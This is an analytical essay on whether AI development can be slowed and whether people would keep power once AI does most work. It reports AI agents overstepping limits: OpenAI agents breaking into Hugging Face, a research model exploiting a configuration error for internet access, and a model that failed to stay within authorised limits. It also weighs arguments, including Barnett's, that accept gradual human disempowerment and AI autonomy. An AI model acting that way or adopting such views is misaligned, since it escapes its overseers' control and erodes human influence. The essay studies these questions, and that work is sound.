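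In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the essay, Luke Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for carts. He doesn't accept the usual explanation that they had no suitable animals, because people can push a wheelbarrow. So a society can know about a useful technology for centuries and not use it. But the example also supports Mechanize's argument, because the Aztecs got on well enough without carts until a rival arrived with steel and horses and, helped by smallpox and thousands of local allies, destroyed their empire.

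Drago's more serious complaint is that no evidence could count against the essay. It first claims that inventions appear almost spontaneously once they are possible, but later limits this to technologies that offer quick and overwhelming advantages. That excludes nuclear power, because coal and gas do the same job, and human cloning, because it would take decades to give anyone an edge. Both exceptions are reasonable. But if people did hold back some kind of AI, a defender could always say that it hadn't offered such an advantage either. To make a testable prediction, Mechanize would have to say beforehand which AI systems offer that advantage and by what date somebody will have built them.

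Even a correct prediction that someone will build a technology would not settle who owns it or whether they use it. The essay calls nuclear weapons the true test of whether humanity can control technology, because nothing else does what they do. Their invention may well have been inevitable, but their spread to many more countries was not. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them in the 1970s, and today nine do. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and nobody has used one in war since 1945.

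Design can vary too. People were always going to want electricity, but they had some choice about how to make it. Drago's example is renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years before it could compete with coal on price.

The essay admits that people can delay a technology, so they can be blamed for hastening one even if it is inevitable. Poisoning someone is still murder, even though everyone eventually dies. Likewise, if full automation is certain to come but people could delay it by twenty years, whoever brings it forward is responsible for those twenty years.

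The founders think they would deserve credit for those years. In the last part of the essay, they argue that full automation is desirable because it could bring much longer lives and an end to chronic pain. These benefits are their reason for hurrying, and the claim that automation is inevitable does not strengthen it. The essay ends with a job advertisement for software engineers. Drago compares this to Marx, who called the revolution a law of history but also wrote a pamphlet to help start it.

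### Musk's reason for joining in

Elon Musk's doubts about human control, in his October interview with Isaacson, concerned a world with a million times more digital than biological intelligence. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), he recorded the interview in August and compared our position to that of chimpanzees, who can't give orders to humans. He thought that AI might take little interest in ruling us, much as people don't usually interfere with chimpanzees in the forest. (Loggers and farmers have destroyed a good deal of that forest without taking any interest in the chimpanzees.)

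If digital intelligence equalled ours today, people would have to double it about twenty times to reach Musk's figure of a million times human intelligence. Each time, someone would have to pay for the chips and the power stations. Musk is one of the people paying, so his forecast depends on him and others continuing to pay.

Musk says that he can't stop the industry and would rather take part and influence it than watch. Other builders feel much the same. In EconTalk's *Hubris, Humility, And The AI Revolution With Walter Isaacson* (2026), Isaacson describes them as trapped in a race that none of them can pause. But Musk leaves out a third option, which is to ask for a limit that binds everyone, himself included. He backed a call for something like that in September.

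### How long earlier restraint lasted

In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments that moved genes between organisms. The pause held for about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with safety rules. The rules called for riskier experiments to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, which researchers then bred. The authorities loosened the rules within a few years, and the first drug made with the new methods, human insulin, went on sale in 1982. Genetic engineering continued, but the biologists had agreed on precautions before the paused experiments resumed.

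Restraint on nuclear power lasted far longer in the United States, where regulators approved no new reactor for construction between 1978 and 2012. High costs were a major reason, along with public fear. Other countries kept building reactors, and France came to get most of its electricity from them. Mechanize's explanation fits this case well, because Americans could burn coal and gas instead.

Editing the genes of human embryos, so that the changes pass to later generations, became practical in the 2010s. Many countries forbid anyone to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had done so and that twin girls had been born. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and the practice did not catch on in the following years. The restraint failed to prevent the first case but seems to have prevented many others. Similar restraint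 might not be enough for AI if a single system could take control.

The worst precedent for steering AI development is the ban on biological weapons. Governments agreed to it in 1972 but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed, then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for most of the next two decades.

These cases suggest that restraint lasts longest when people have a substitute or when the benefits come slowly, and that a ban on something with military value needs inspectors. Advanced AI could bring large benefits quickly and has no obvious substitute, which supports Mechanize's position. However, companies train the most capable systems in enormous data centres, which are much harder to hide than a laboratory.

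### The brakes of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI progress might outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They said the world lacks the tools to set the pace deliberately and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Many people building AI therefore agree that nobody can yet steer the whole industry, but they treat this as a problem to solve.

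Individual companies can pause development. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned runs on hold for longer, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Smaller runs continued. OpenAI says that tighter security has brought "great cost and delays" to its research. In September it paused training of its most capable models again, because a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed training on 1 October and disclosed this three weeks later (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

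These decisions show that competition doesn't force a company to keep every training run going or release every model it builds. But OpenAI paused training only briefly, and did so to repair its own security. Those pauses give little evidence about whether it would stop for a year while rivals caught up.

Anthropic's record is better evidence for the inevitability argument, because a company that took the danger seriously made a voluntary promise and then found it too hard to keep. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

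Nine months later Anthropic slowed down anyway. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that it was delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, a company that loses six weeks of the year still makes about 1.8 times as much progress as the year before. Anthropic will lose less than that, because its smaller experiments are continuing (UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026)). It has also moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to making them safer, and is moving more than a hundred other employees.

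Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the pause had happened, since nobody else saw the original date or will see the training begin. The author does believe that something changed, because Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in its stock market flotation documents, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose by almost 16 per cent on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay, but there is little sign that they punished Anthropic for it.

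The companies also say they want a limit that binds all of them. Amodei first called for a slower pace on 12 September, in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", and the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slowdown within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to police themselves. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) found that eleven weeks after Amodei's essay there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

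In his November essay, Amodei therefore asked Congress for rules, including one that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. A company that finished three such models a year would be unable to use its newest model for that work for a total of 180 to 270 days, a far stronger restriction than a single six-week delay. He would also let the government block the training or release of a model.

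Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI replied the same day with a proposal to limit how much smarter than humans an AI may be, and to raise the limit only as safety methods improve. A longer Chinese version of the UA.News article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, reports that OpenAI would rather give up superintelligence than human control. If OpenAI means this, a leading developer rejects Sutton's third step. But Altman and Brockman don't explain in the proposal what the government should do or what would happen to a company that broke the limit.

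Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether, calling a stop "both infeasible and undesirable". Nobody is responsible for failing to make a stop that is infeasible, but if a stop is feasible but undesirable, Anthropic is choosing to continue and has to defend that choice. Amodei also writes that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to set the industry a good example, which pushes others to race too.

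Opposition is much of what prevents a shared limit. Donald Trump says the United States opposes anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence. David Sacks, who co-chairs his council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and start-ups can't. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, doesn't think the industry needs to slow down. Competition law is another obstacle, because a private agreement between rivals to slow down might count as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal, and Congress could pass a law allowing it.

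Sacks may be right about start-ups. But when a government could limit AI and doesn't want to, its refusal doesn't show that limits are impossible. Mechanize can answer that its founders predicted this refusal, because they think no country will give up so large an advantage. The refusal is some evidence for their view, though a different president or Congress might decide differently.

The hardest case is China. In September the US and Chinese governments set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting AI incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that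 no written statement from the talks included this. It is still mildly encouraging that they reached any understanding about military AI, where each side has most reason to fear falling behind. But they announced no limit on how fast either country develops AI, and no way for either to check what the other is doing.

Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that this gap matters more than anything Congress could do. He thinks it would take many years of slower development to make the risk very small. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States could use up its lead and still not have enough time. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed,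 he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China.

### How anyone could find out

Nobody has yet tried a binding limit on AI development with inspectors, so neither side has direct evidence of whether one would work. The best test would be for the United States and China to adopt one and see how long they kept to it once it required sacrifices. If both kept to it for ten years while able to build more capable AI, Mechanize would be wrong on any timescale that matters to most people now alive. Lifland's plan would look hopeless if either country cheated within two years and the inspectors missed it.

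Some of the evidence could come sooner. Engineers could test how reliably inspectors can tell what a data centre is being used for. Placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, as Amodei proposes, would show whether outsiders can confirm a pause like Anthropic's. Researchers could measure how quickly the cost of building a system of a given ability falls. Suppose a dangerous system costs $10 billion to train today and the cost falls by two-thirds every year. After five years it would cost about $41 million, which thousands of companies could afford. A limit that a few governments could enforce now would by then be very hard to enforce, and the danger would remain unless people had used the five years to make such systems safe or to build defences against them.

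An AI company that believes no limit on AI development can work could help test this by letting inspectors in. If it lobbies against limits instead, it can't fairly cite their absence as proof that no one can control AI development.

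## Whether people would keep power once AI does the work

"Gradual Disempowerment", a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, describes how people could lose control of the future if AI only keeps getting better at the work that makes people useful to the institutions around them. This could happen even if AI systems never did things their makers had forbidden, which was the behaviour that caused much of the alarm about AI in 2026.

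### Why institutions serve people

People influence states and companies deliberately, by voting, suing or taking their business elsewhere, but also by being needed. A government that lives on income tax has a reason to keep its people healthy and employed, whoever wins the election. A general who wants to clear a square needs soldiers willing to do it, and a newspaper needs readers. Kulveit and his co-authors think this dependence does a lot to keep institutions serving people's interests, and that it will fade as AI supplies the labour, taxes, soldiers and attention.

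*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), a critical study of such scenarios, describes how the paper applies this idea to three systems. In the economy, AI replaces both workers and the people who decide what companies do. In culture, AI produces more and more of what people read and watch, and may exploit their weaknesses. In politics, an efficient AI-run bureaucracy governs without giving citizens any real part in it.

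Changes in each system can speed up changes in the others. Workers who lose their wages have less to give to parties, unions and newspapers. Media funded by AI companies can then tell voters that slow human decisions are dangerous. If those voters elect a government that automates its own offices, more people lose their wages. Today one system often corrects another, as when voters pass a law against something employers do. If all three change in the same direction, people may have no institution strong enough to correct them.

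### A state that no longer lives on wages

Imagine a country with 10 million workers who earn $40,000 each and pay a quarter of it in tax. They provide $100 billion of the state's revenue, and AI companies provide another $10 billion. The health minister proposes a programme that costs $5 billion a year and would raise everyone's earnings by 6 per cent, because fewer people would be off sick. Earnings would rise by $24 billion and the treasury would collect $6 billion of that, so even a finance minister who cared only about the budget would approve.

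Twenty years later, AI does most of the work. Total wages have fallen to a tenth of what they were and bring in $10 billion in tax, while AI companies pay $200 billion. The same programme would earn the treasury only $600 million. The state is almost twice as rich, so it could afford the programme more easily, but it would lose $4.4 billion a year on it.

The workers have also lost bargaining power. A strike by half of them would now cost the state about 2 per cent of its revenue, down from about 45 per cent in the first period. If AI companies that pay a fifth of their industry's taxes threatened to move abroad, they would now put 19 per cent of the state's revenue at risk, up from 2 per cent in the first period.

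But the constitution hasn't changed, and the workers can still vote. A party that promised to share out $100 billion of the AI revenue would be offering each of them $10,000 a year, and it should do well in an election. So the workers aren't disempowered just because the treasury no longer depends on them. Their votes would also have to count for less once they aren't needed.

People might keep power once AI does the work, but elections could become less secure. They are safe partly because a ruler who ignores the result still needs millions of people to turn up for work. In March 1920, a group of German officers and politicians seized Berlin and declared a new government under Wolfgang Kapp. Workers went on a general strike, officials refused to carry out Kapp's orders, and the coup collapsed within a week. If machines had run the power stations and ministries and carried out commands from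 whoever held the passwords, his government might have lasted much longer.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments should tax AI before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. Such a tax could support people who had lost their wages, but it would also make the state depend on AI for revenue, which is how the trouble in the example starts. A government could reduce that problem by paying the money straight to citizens, so that it never came to rely on the revenue itself. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly share of its oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could.

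### The comparison with oil states

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago, who also wrote *Technocalvinism*, and Rudolf Laine compare a state that lives on AI with one that lives on oil. They think oil states are existing examples of states that can do without their people. They say that powerful organisations look after people because people bring in money and can threaten those organisations' hold on power. A ruler who gets his money from oil has less reason to build schools. Economists call the tendency of resource-rich countries to do badly the resource curse.

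Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil. Oil runs out, so rulers have some reason to prepare for a future without it, and in the meantime they still need human soldiers and clerks. *The Intelligence Curse* suggests that people should start to worry when the share of their country's revenue that comes from AI companies approaches the share that oil provides in Norway (about 30 per cent) or Saudi Arabia (75 per cent). By comparison, corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of average government revenue in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, in 2022.

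The oil states themselves have turned out very differently from one another. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 a head from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had the same autocrat for decades. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to only 109. (*Position* claims that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is simply wrong.)

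Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, two political scientists quoted by Drago and Laine, argue that some rulers spent money on their people because they feared a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect anyone from a state with advanced AI, which could find the plotters early and defeat an uprising with drones. They put more hope in the example of Norway, which had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil. Its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 for each Norwegian.

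How much we can learn from oil depends first on whether the resource curse exists. Krugman calls it a "familiar though controversial" idea. Smith and Waldner suggest in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that it may hold only in certain places or periods, such as after the price rises of the 1970s. The United States and Canada industrialised partly on resource revenues and remained democracies.

AI also differs from oil as a business. An oil field keeps most of its value even if its owner does nothing, but an AI company has to keep spending to stay ahead of its rivals, and competition could push prices down until the company makes little profit to tax. Oil states also sell to foreigners who earn their money in other ways, and there would be no such foreigners if AI replaced workers everywhere. Drago and Laine reply that the owners of AI, land and power stations could keep trading with one another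 and with governments to pursue goals such as security or a colony on Mars.

Norway is good evidence that a democracy can survive an oil windfall. But roughly 70 per cent of the Norwegian state's revenue comes from other sources, including taxes on people at work, so the state has continued to depend on its citizens. No oil state shows what happens when a government needs hardly anyone. And in the worst oil states a small group of people rules, so the comparison supports a fear of rule by a few people better than a fear that AI will rule everyone, including those few.

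### Living as owners

Some accelerationists accept that AI will do the work but deny that this should frighten us. Barnett (2025) warns in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that AI might push wages below what a person needs to live. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* expects labour's share of income to approach zero eventually, even if a few top entertainers do well. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* gives some evidence on the other side by describing how Starbucks automated more of its coffee-making and then reversed the decision. That suggests some customers value human service, but those customers had wages to pay for it, and few people care whether a human checks their tax return.

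Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, the three founders of Mechanize, argue in *Life after work* (2025) that people can prosper while wages collapse, because they can also live on investments, rent and government payments. They point out that children used to work on farms and in factories, and that we don't think a modern ten-year-old is worse off for having no wage. They calculate that if American output rose tenfold and tax revenue kept pace, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

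They offer Qatar as a model. Migrants make up about 94 per cent of its workforce, while Qatari citizens receive minimum pensions of over $5,700 a month and can retire at 50. After full automation, all of humanity could live like Qataris, with AIs in place of the migrants.

Qatar's citizens are rich, but an emir rules them. They elected most of an advisory council for the first time in 2021, and in 2024 about nine in ten of those who voted in a referendum approved changes that abolished those elections. Like Monaco's rich foreigners, Qataris live comfortably without political power, and many may not miss it.

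Barnett and his co-authors concede that people who own almost nothing when automation arrives could be "out of luck" and might even starve. They consider this unlikely in rich democracies, where social spending has grown over a century from less than 10 per cent of national income to between 15 and 35 per cent. But throughout that century states needed workers and, in two world wars, soldiers, so the trend can't show what states will do when they no longer need either. Still, much of the money goes to pensioners, from whom governments expect no financial return, and this supports Barnett and his co-authors' view.

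The founders also say even small holdings should be enough. The poorer half of American households own about $60,000 on average. If that grew tenfold and paid 4 per cent a year, it would bring in $24,000, enough for a modest life. But much of what they own is in homes and cars, which may not rise in value with the shares of AI companies, and many households have no net wealth at all. Only about one person in six lives in a high-income country, and a Nigerian who loses her job can't vote to raise taxes on companies in California.

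All this income depends on the law. RNWY, a blog about AI, reports that the economist Robin Hanson compares humans in the far future to retirees, who have few skills to offer and mostly need others to respect their property. He would worry more about whether AIs obey the law than about whether they share our values, since we can observe only their obedience. If AIs keep the peace among themselves with the same property law that protects us, robbing humans would put the AIs' own property at risk.

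This is a strong argument, since we rely every day on strangers who don't love us but do respect contracts. But pensioners have other protection. The people who pay for their pensions expect to be old one day, and many have parents who are already old. AIs would have neither reason to support humans. The law can also exclude one group without collapsing for everyone else. Until 1870 an English wife's earnings belonged to her husband, yet men still trusted one another's contracts.

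Salib and Goldstein (2026) want to let AIs make contracts, hold property and sue when someone wrongs them. They use game theory to argue that current law puts humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other, whatever the other does, even though the conflict would badly harm both. An AI that can't own anything has little to lose by attacking. If AIs had these rights, both sides could gain from trade, and attacking would mean giving up those gains.

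However, an AI that can own property can come to own a lot of it. Suppose AIs start with 1 per cent as much wealth as humans, and their wealth grows by 10 per cent a year while human wealth grows by 3 per cent. After 70 years AIs own as much as humans do, and after 140 years they own a hundred times as much. This requires no theft, and human wealth still grows nearly eightfold in the first 70 years. Humanity could stay peaceful, prosperous and law-abiding and still end up with very little say in what happens.

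Barnett is willing to accept this. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, he distinguishes violent disempowerment from "peaceful human disempowerment", in which humanity's share of wealth, prestige and decision-making shrinks but individual people may do very well. He compares humanity to the landed aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution, when many lords grew richer even as their class lost its dominance. Like Shiller, he considers it a prejudice to prefer biological minds, though he would extend freedoms to AIs cautiously and restrict any that behaved dangerously.

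Barnett describes the result as humans and AIs sharing power. But he also says human influence could fall "eventually to a very low level", and if it stayed there, humans would be disempowered in the full sense. So at least one prominent accelerationist knows the objection, uses the word "disempowerment" himself, and says preventing it shouldn't be our overriding aim.

A reader of his essay found a weak point in the comparison. The aristocracy lost its share because other people earned wages and kept them. But anyone can copy an AI, so competition between copies would probably push its pay down to the cost of running it. Humans start with all the wealth, so on this view AIs could come to own more than we do only if we changed the law or gave them money.

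### Owners and voters with AI on their side

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, rejects much of "Gradual Disempowerment" on the same reasoning. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that if AIs earn no wages, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, competition will keep those wages low, or governments can tax them at more than 50%. He adds that owners don't have to understand the new economy, because they can get AIs to invest for them.

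Davidson makes a similar argument about culture and the state. AI may produce most films and articles, but people with money will decide which ones succeed. Citizens who can't follow politics could each have an AI that represents their interests. The tenant whose AI drafted her defence could also have it read a 900-page housing bill and identify the clause that would raise her rent and the members of parliament who were undecided.

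He agrees that most people could lose power. But he can't see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would also lose theirs if their AIs are honest and obedient. Their advisers would tell them exactly what was about to happen, and they would be few enough to make a deal. He guesses that a world where everyone loses power despite obedient AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by disobedient AI. On this account, the argument mostly describes rule by a few people. The economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel also expect this. Mowshowitz reports in *Dos Capital* that they expect wealth to pile up in the hands of those who own capital and leave it to their descendants.

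David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the original paper, finds it easier to imagine the few losing control because English kings once held nearly all the power and became figureheads. Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king can't set the rates or spend the money. Shareholders in AI companies could likewise end up with the merely nominal ownership that Land described.

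The English kings are a good example of authority that survives only as a title, but they knew they were losing the rest of it. Charles I was beheaded in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688. Their opponents had armies and wanted to rule. Duvenaud and his co-authors need to identify something that would take power from people as those opponents took it from the kings, even when AIs have no wish to rule.

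Their best candidate for what would take power from people is competition. Suppose two companies differ only in that one lets AI decide everything and the other keeps people in charge. If human oversight cuts growth from 12 per cent a year to 10, the automated company will be about twice as large after 40 years, which leaves plenty of time to pass a law. If oversight cuts growth from 30 per cent to 10, the automated company will be about five times as large after only ten years. Its owners may keep the profits, but they will have learned that using their authority would eliminate most of the company's growth.

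Honest advisers can't remove this pressure, because people can understand a shared problem and still fail to solve it. For example, the UN's panel of climate scientists published its first report in 1990, and yearly global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since then. Davidson's few dozen leaders would have an easier task than nearly 200 governments, though they would have more to gain by cheating one another.

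Having her own AI doesn't remove the pressure on a person either, because knowing more doesn't necessarily give her leverage. The tenant may know exactly which clause will hurt her and still have nothing the government needs. If landlords can pay for a thousand times more computing power than she can, she may also lose the public argument.

Davidson also thinks a slow process would give people time to see what is going wrong and respond, with powerful AI to help them. Jedlička goes further and accuses Kulveit and his co-authors of technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society follows. He says they describe feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as protest, political conflict and people's dislike of being pushed around. He expects the anticipation of very powerful AI to be enough to cause upheaval,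 much as a rumour that a bank is failing can lead its customers to withdraw their money.

Jedlička's argument is a fair criticism of any forecast that assumes nobody will resist, and 2026 has already seen protests and resignations. But resistance needs leverage, and people lose leverage as AI takes over their work. The strikers of 1920 could stop a coup because the country couldn't run without them. Jedlička's argument and the original paper are compatible if resistance works early and fails late, in which case "we can deal with it when it comes" is dangerous advice.

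### Evidence from work, persuasion and incidents

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude, its AI model, "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, compared with under 1 per cent in February. If these figures are roughly right, AI is quickly taking over skilled work in at least one place. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figures could be too high. But if the ratings were inflated by the same factor in both months, the true share still rose steeply.

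The measure covers only one company, Anthropic, whose staff know AI better than almost anyone and whose work suits it unusually well. It also covers only who does the work, and people still supervise the work Claude leads. To learn whether they are losing control, we would need to know how often they overrule Claude and how far behind Anthropic would fall if they stopped using it for a month.

In an August 2026 update to their study of American employment, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. This fits the idea that employers are starting to need people less, and young people also have the fewest assets to live on if they can't find work. But the gap could have other causes, such as exposed industries having hired too many people a few years earlier. The update's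 title begins "No Widespread Displacement", and states still get most of their income from people who work. We can't yet tell from this figure whether anyone has lost political power.

The strongest evidence about culture comes from *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford. It found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. The donations were real money, so the AI changed people's behavior as well as their stated views. This weakens Davidson's argument that people will control culture by choosing what to consume, because a sufficiently persuasive AI can change what they choose.

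The result shows that a campaign no longer needs thousands of volunteers to be persuasive, and a party without volunteers has fewer people it must keep happy. It doesn't show that AI can control a country's opinions. Voters hear from many sides over several years, and if every party has an equally persuasive AI, the effects may largely cancel out. The AI in such a study also works for the people who set it up.

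Davidson's reassurance depends on AIs doing what their owners ask. The incidents of 2026, in which laboratories' agents acted outside their authorised scope, show that AIs don't yet do this reliably. But the incidents are poor evidence for gradual disempowerment, which could happen even if AIs were perfectly obedient. They were also sudden and alarming, so people noticed and the companies paused some of their work. A slight yearly fall in tax revenue from wages would not prompt a similar pause.

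Together, these findings support the first half of the argument, that AI can increasingly replace people in work and persuasion. They provide very little evidence about whether institutions will then stop serving people, which is the second half. Both sides have to argue that half from history, which has no example of a state that could do without nearly all its people.

### What would settle it

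*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes rating human agency from 0 to 1, where 0 means people have no meaningful influence and 1 means they have strong influence. It keeps this rating separate from the probability that a loss of agency would be permanent. The distinction is useful because a country that scored 0.3 could recover after the next election, while one that scored 0.8 could be about to make an irreversible mistake. Researchers can't measure either number directly, but they could measure several things that bear on them.

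Governments already publish revenue and spending figures that researchers could use to test this mechanism. If it is real, countries where the share of government revenue from AI companies rises fastest should spend less on schools and health, relative to what they can afford, than similar countries do, whereas Barnett and his co-authors' view implies they should spend more. Comparing democracies with autocracies would show whether AI revenue can work out as well for other countries as oil revenue has for Norway.

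Researchers could also track whether governments still do what most voters want. In 2014 Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared American policy with public opinion on 1,779 questions and found that average citizens had little independent influence once the wishes of the rich and of organised interests were taken into account. Other researchers dispute this, partly because the rich and the middle class agree on most questions. The same method could reveal a change over time. The most informative cases would be those where a clear majority wants one thing and the big AI companies want another. If majorities got their way in those cases as often when AI did half the work as when it did a tenth, that would be strong evidence against the argument Kulveit and his co-authors make.

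The most direct test is to measure how hard it is for people to take a decision back from the AI. A hospital, bank or tax office could run a yearly drill in which staff overrule the AI for a week, or work without it, and publish how much slower and more expensive the week was. If the added time and expense were moderate and stayed steady from year to year, that would suggest people were still delegating. If they doubled every year until no manager dared to hold the drill, people would have lost control of that institution, even if its rules still gave them the final say.

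## Whether the slower alternatives also take power from people

Accelerationists argue that the people who want to slow AI down would also disempower humans. They say that limits would leave AI in the hands of a few governments and firms, and that many safety advocates also intend to let machines rule, as long as the machines are aligned.

### Do limits leave AI in fewer hands?

In his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", Marc Andreessen compares the campaign for AI rules to Prohibition, when Baptists campaigned against alcohol for moral reasons and bootleggers grew rich from the ban. He casts the people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists and the big AI companies as the bootleggers, who would use the rules to keep out start-ups and freely available models. His evidence is that America's biggest banks grew even bigger after the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in response to the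 2008 financial crisis.

But the number of American commercial banks had already fallen from more than 14,000 in the mid-1980s to about 6,500 by 2010, so much of the consolidation came before the law. Afterwards, though, new banks almost stopped opening, partly because of low interest rates and probably also because of the cost of complying with the new rules. An AI licence could have the same effect. If it cost $20 million, a company that spends billions on training could easily pay, but a start-up with $5 million could not. Exempting small models wouldn't help a start-up that wanted to compete with the leaders.

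Richard Sutton warns more broadly against centralised control. At a 2025 conference in Edmonton, he counted letters asking for a pause, limits on computing power, and attempts to align AIs with people's goals as calls for such control (BetaKit, *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear*). He prefers "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit. But if nobody aligns AIs with people's goals, some of the decentralised power will belong to machines. His argument is at least as much for protecting AIs from humans as for protecting humans from one another, so it doesn't help someone who wants people to stay in charge.

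The race so far hasn't spread AI very widely either. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, can design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. This is because a leading chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars, not because of any licensing law. In a 2025 study of about 500 AI supercomputers, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of the computing power had risen from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent. Governments and universities held most of the rest. About three-quarters of the total was in the United States.

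Guillaume Verdon's main fear is that one company or state will get far ahead, and the evidence on this point is more favorable to his argument. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, OpenAI's newest model in late 2026 matched Anthropic's on one index of capability and was slightly behind on another. So fast rivals can keep up with each other, at least for now, but there are very few of them.

Verdon also hopes that everyone will own a personal AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave the podcaster Luisa Rodriguez a reason to doubt that this would spread power. If one to five companies each run a million copies of one to three top models, he said, about ten minds would decide almost everything. Even if eight billion people each had an assistant, the assistants might share ten sets of values and make the same mistakes. Models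 that people can download and retrain would add variety if they were nearly as capable as the best.

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo et al., AI Futures Project, 2026) argues that a race would concentrate power even if the companies managed to align their AIs, because for some months a tiny group of people, or a single person, would control the world's only army of superintelligences. How much a few months matter depends on how fast AI is improving. If its abilities double every year, a company with a three-month lead is about 19 per cent ahead. If AI builds better AI and its abilities double every month, the same lead makes the company's AI eight times as capable as its rivals'. Competition therefore protects people best if AI doesn't speed up its own development very much, which is awkward for accelerationists because they want rapid progress.

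### Vitalik Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, worries about both dangerous AI and the people who might take control to prevent it. In his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", he proposed d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. He agrees with accelerationists that technology has mostly been good, but thinks it matters which technologies come first. He would speed up those that help people protect themselves without depending on a central authority, such as better air filters, faster vaccines, software that is hard to break into, and tools for checking claims online.

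He argues that people need a powerful protector when attacking is easy, but can govern themselves in smaller communities when defending is easy. One of his examples is Switzerland, whose mountains make it easier to defend. Likewise, if the air in every school and office hardly spread disease, an engineered virus would do less harm, and the government would have less reason to watch every biology laboratory or confine people to their homes.

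One difficulty for d/acc is that many technologies help both attackers and defenders. An AI that finds flaws in software lets the owner repair them, but it also lets a thief exploit them. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe suggested in 2019 that as both sides invest more, better tools may at first mostly help attackers find a way in, but may later help defenders find nearly every flaw before anyone can use it. If they are right, d/acc could work in the end, but only after a dangerous period.

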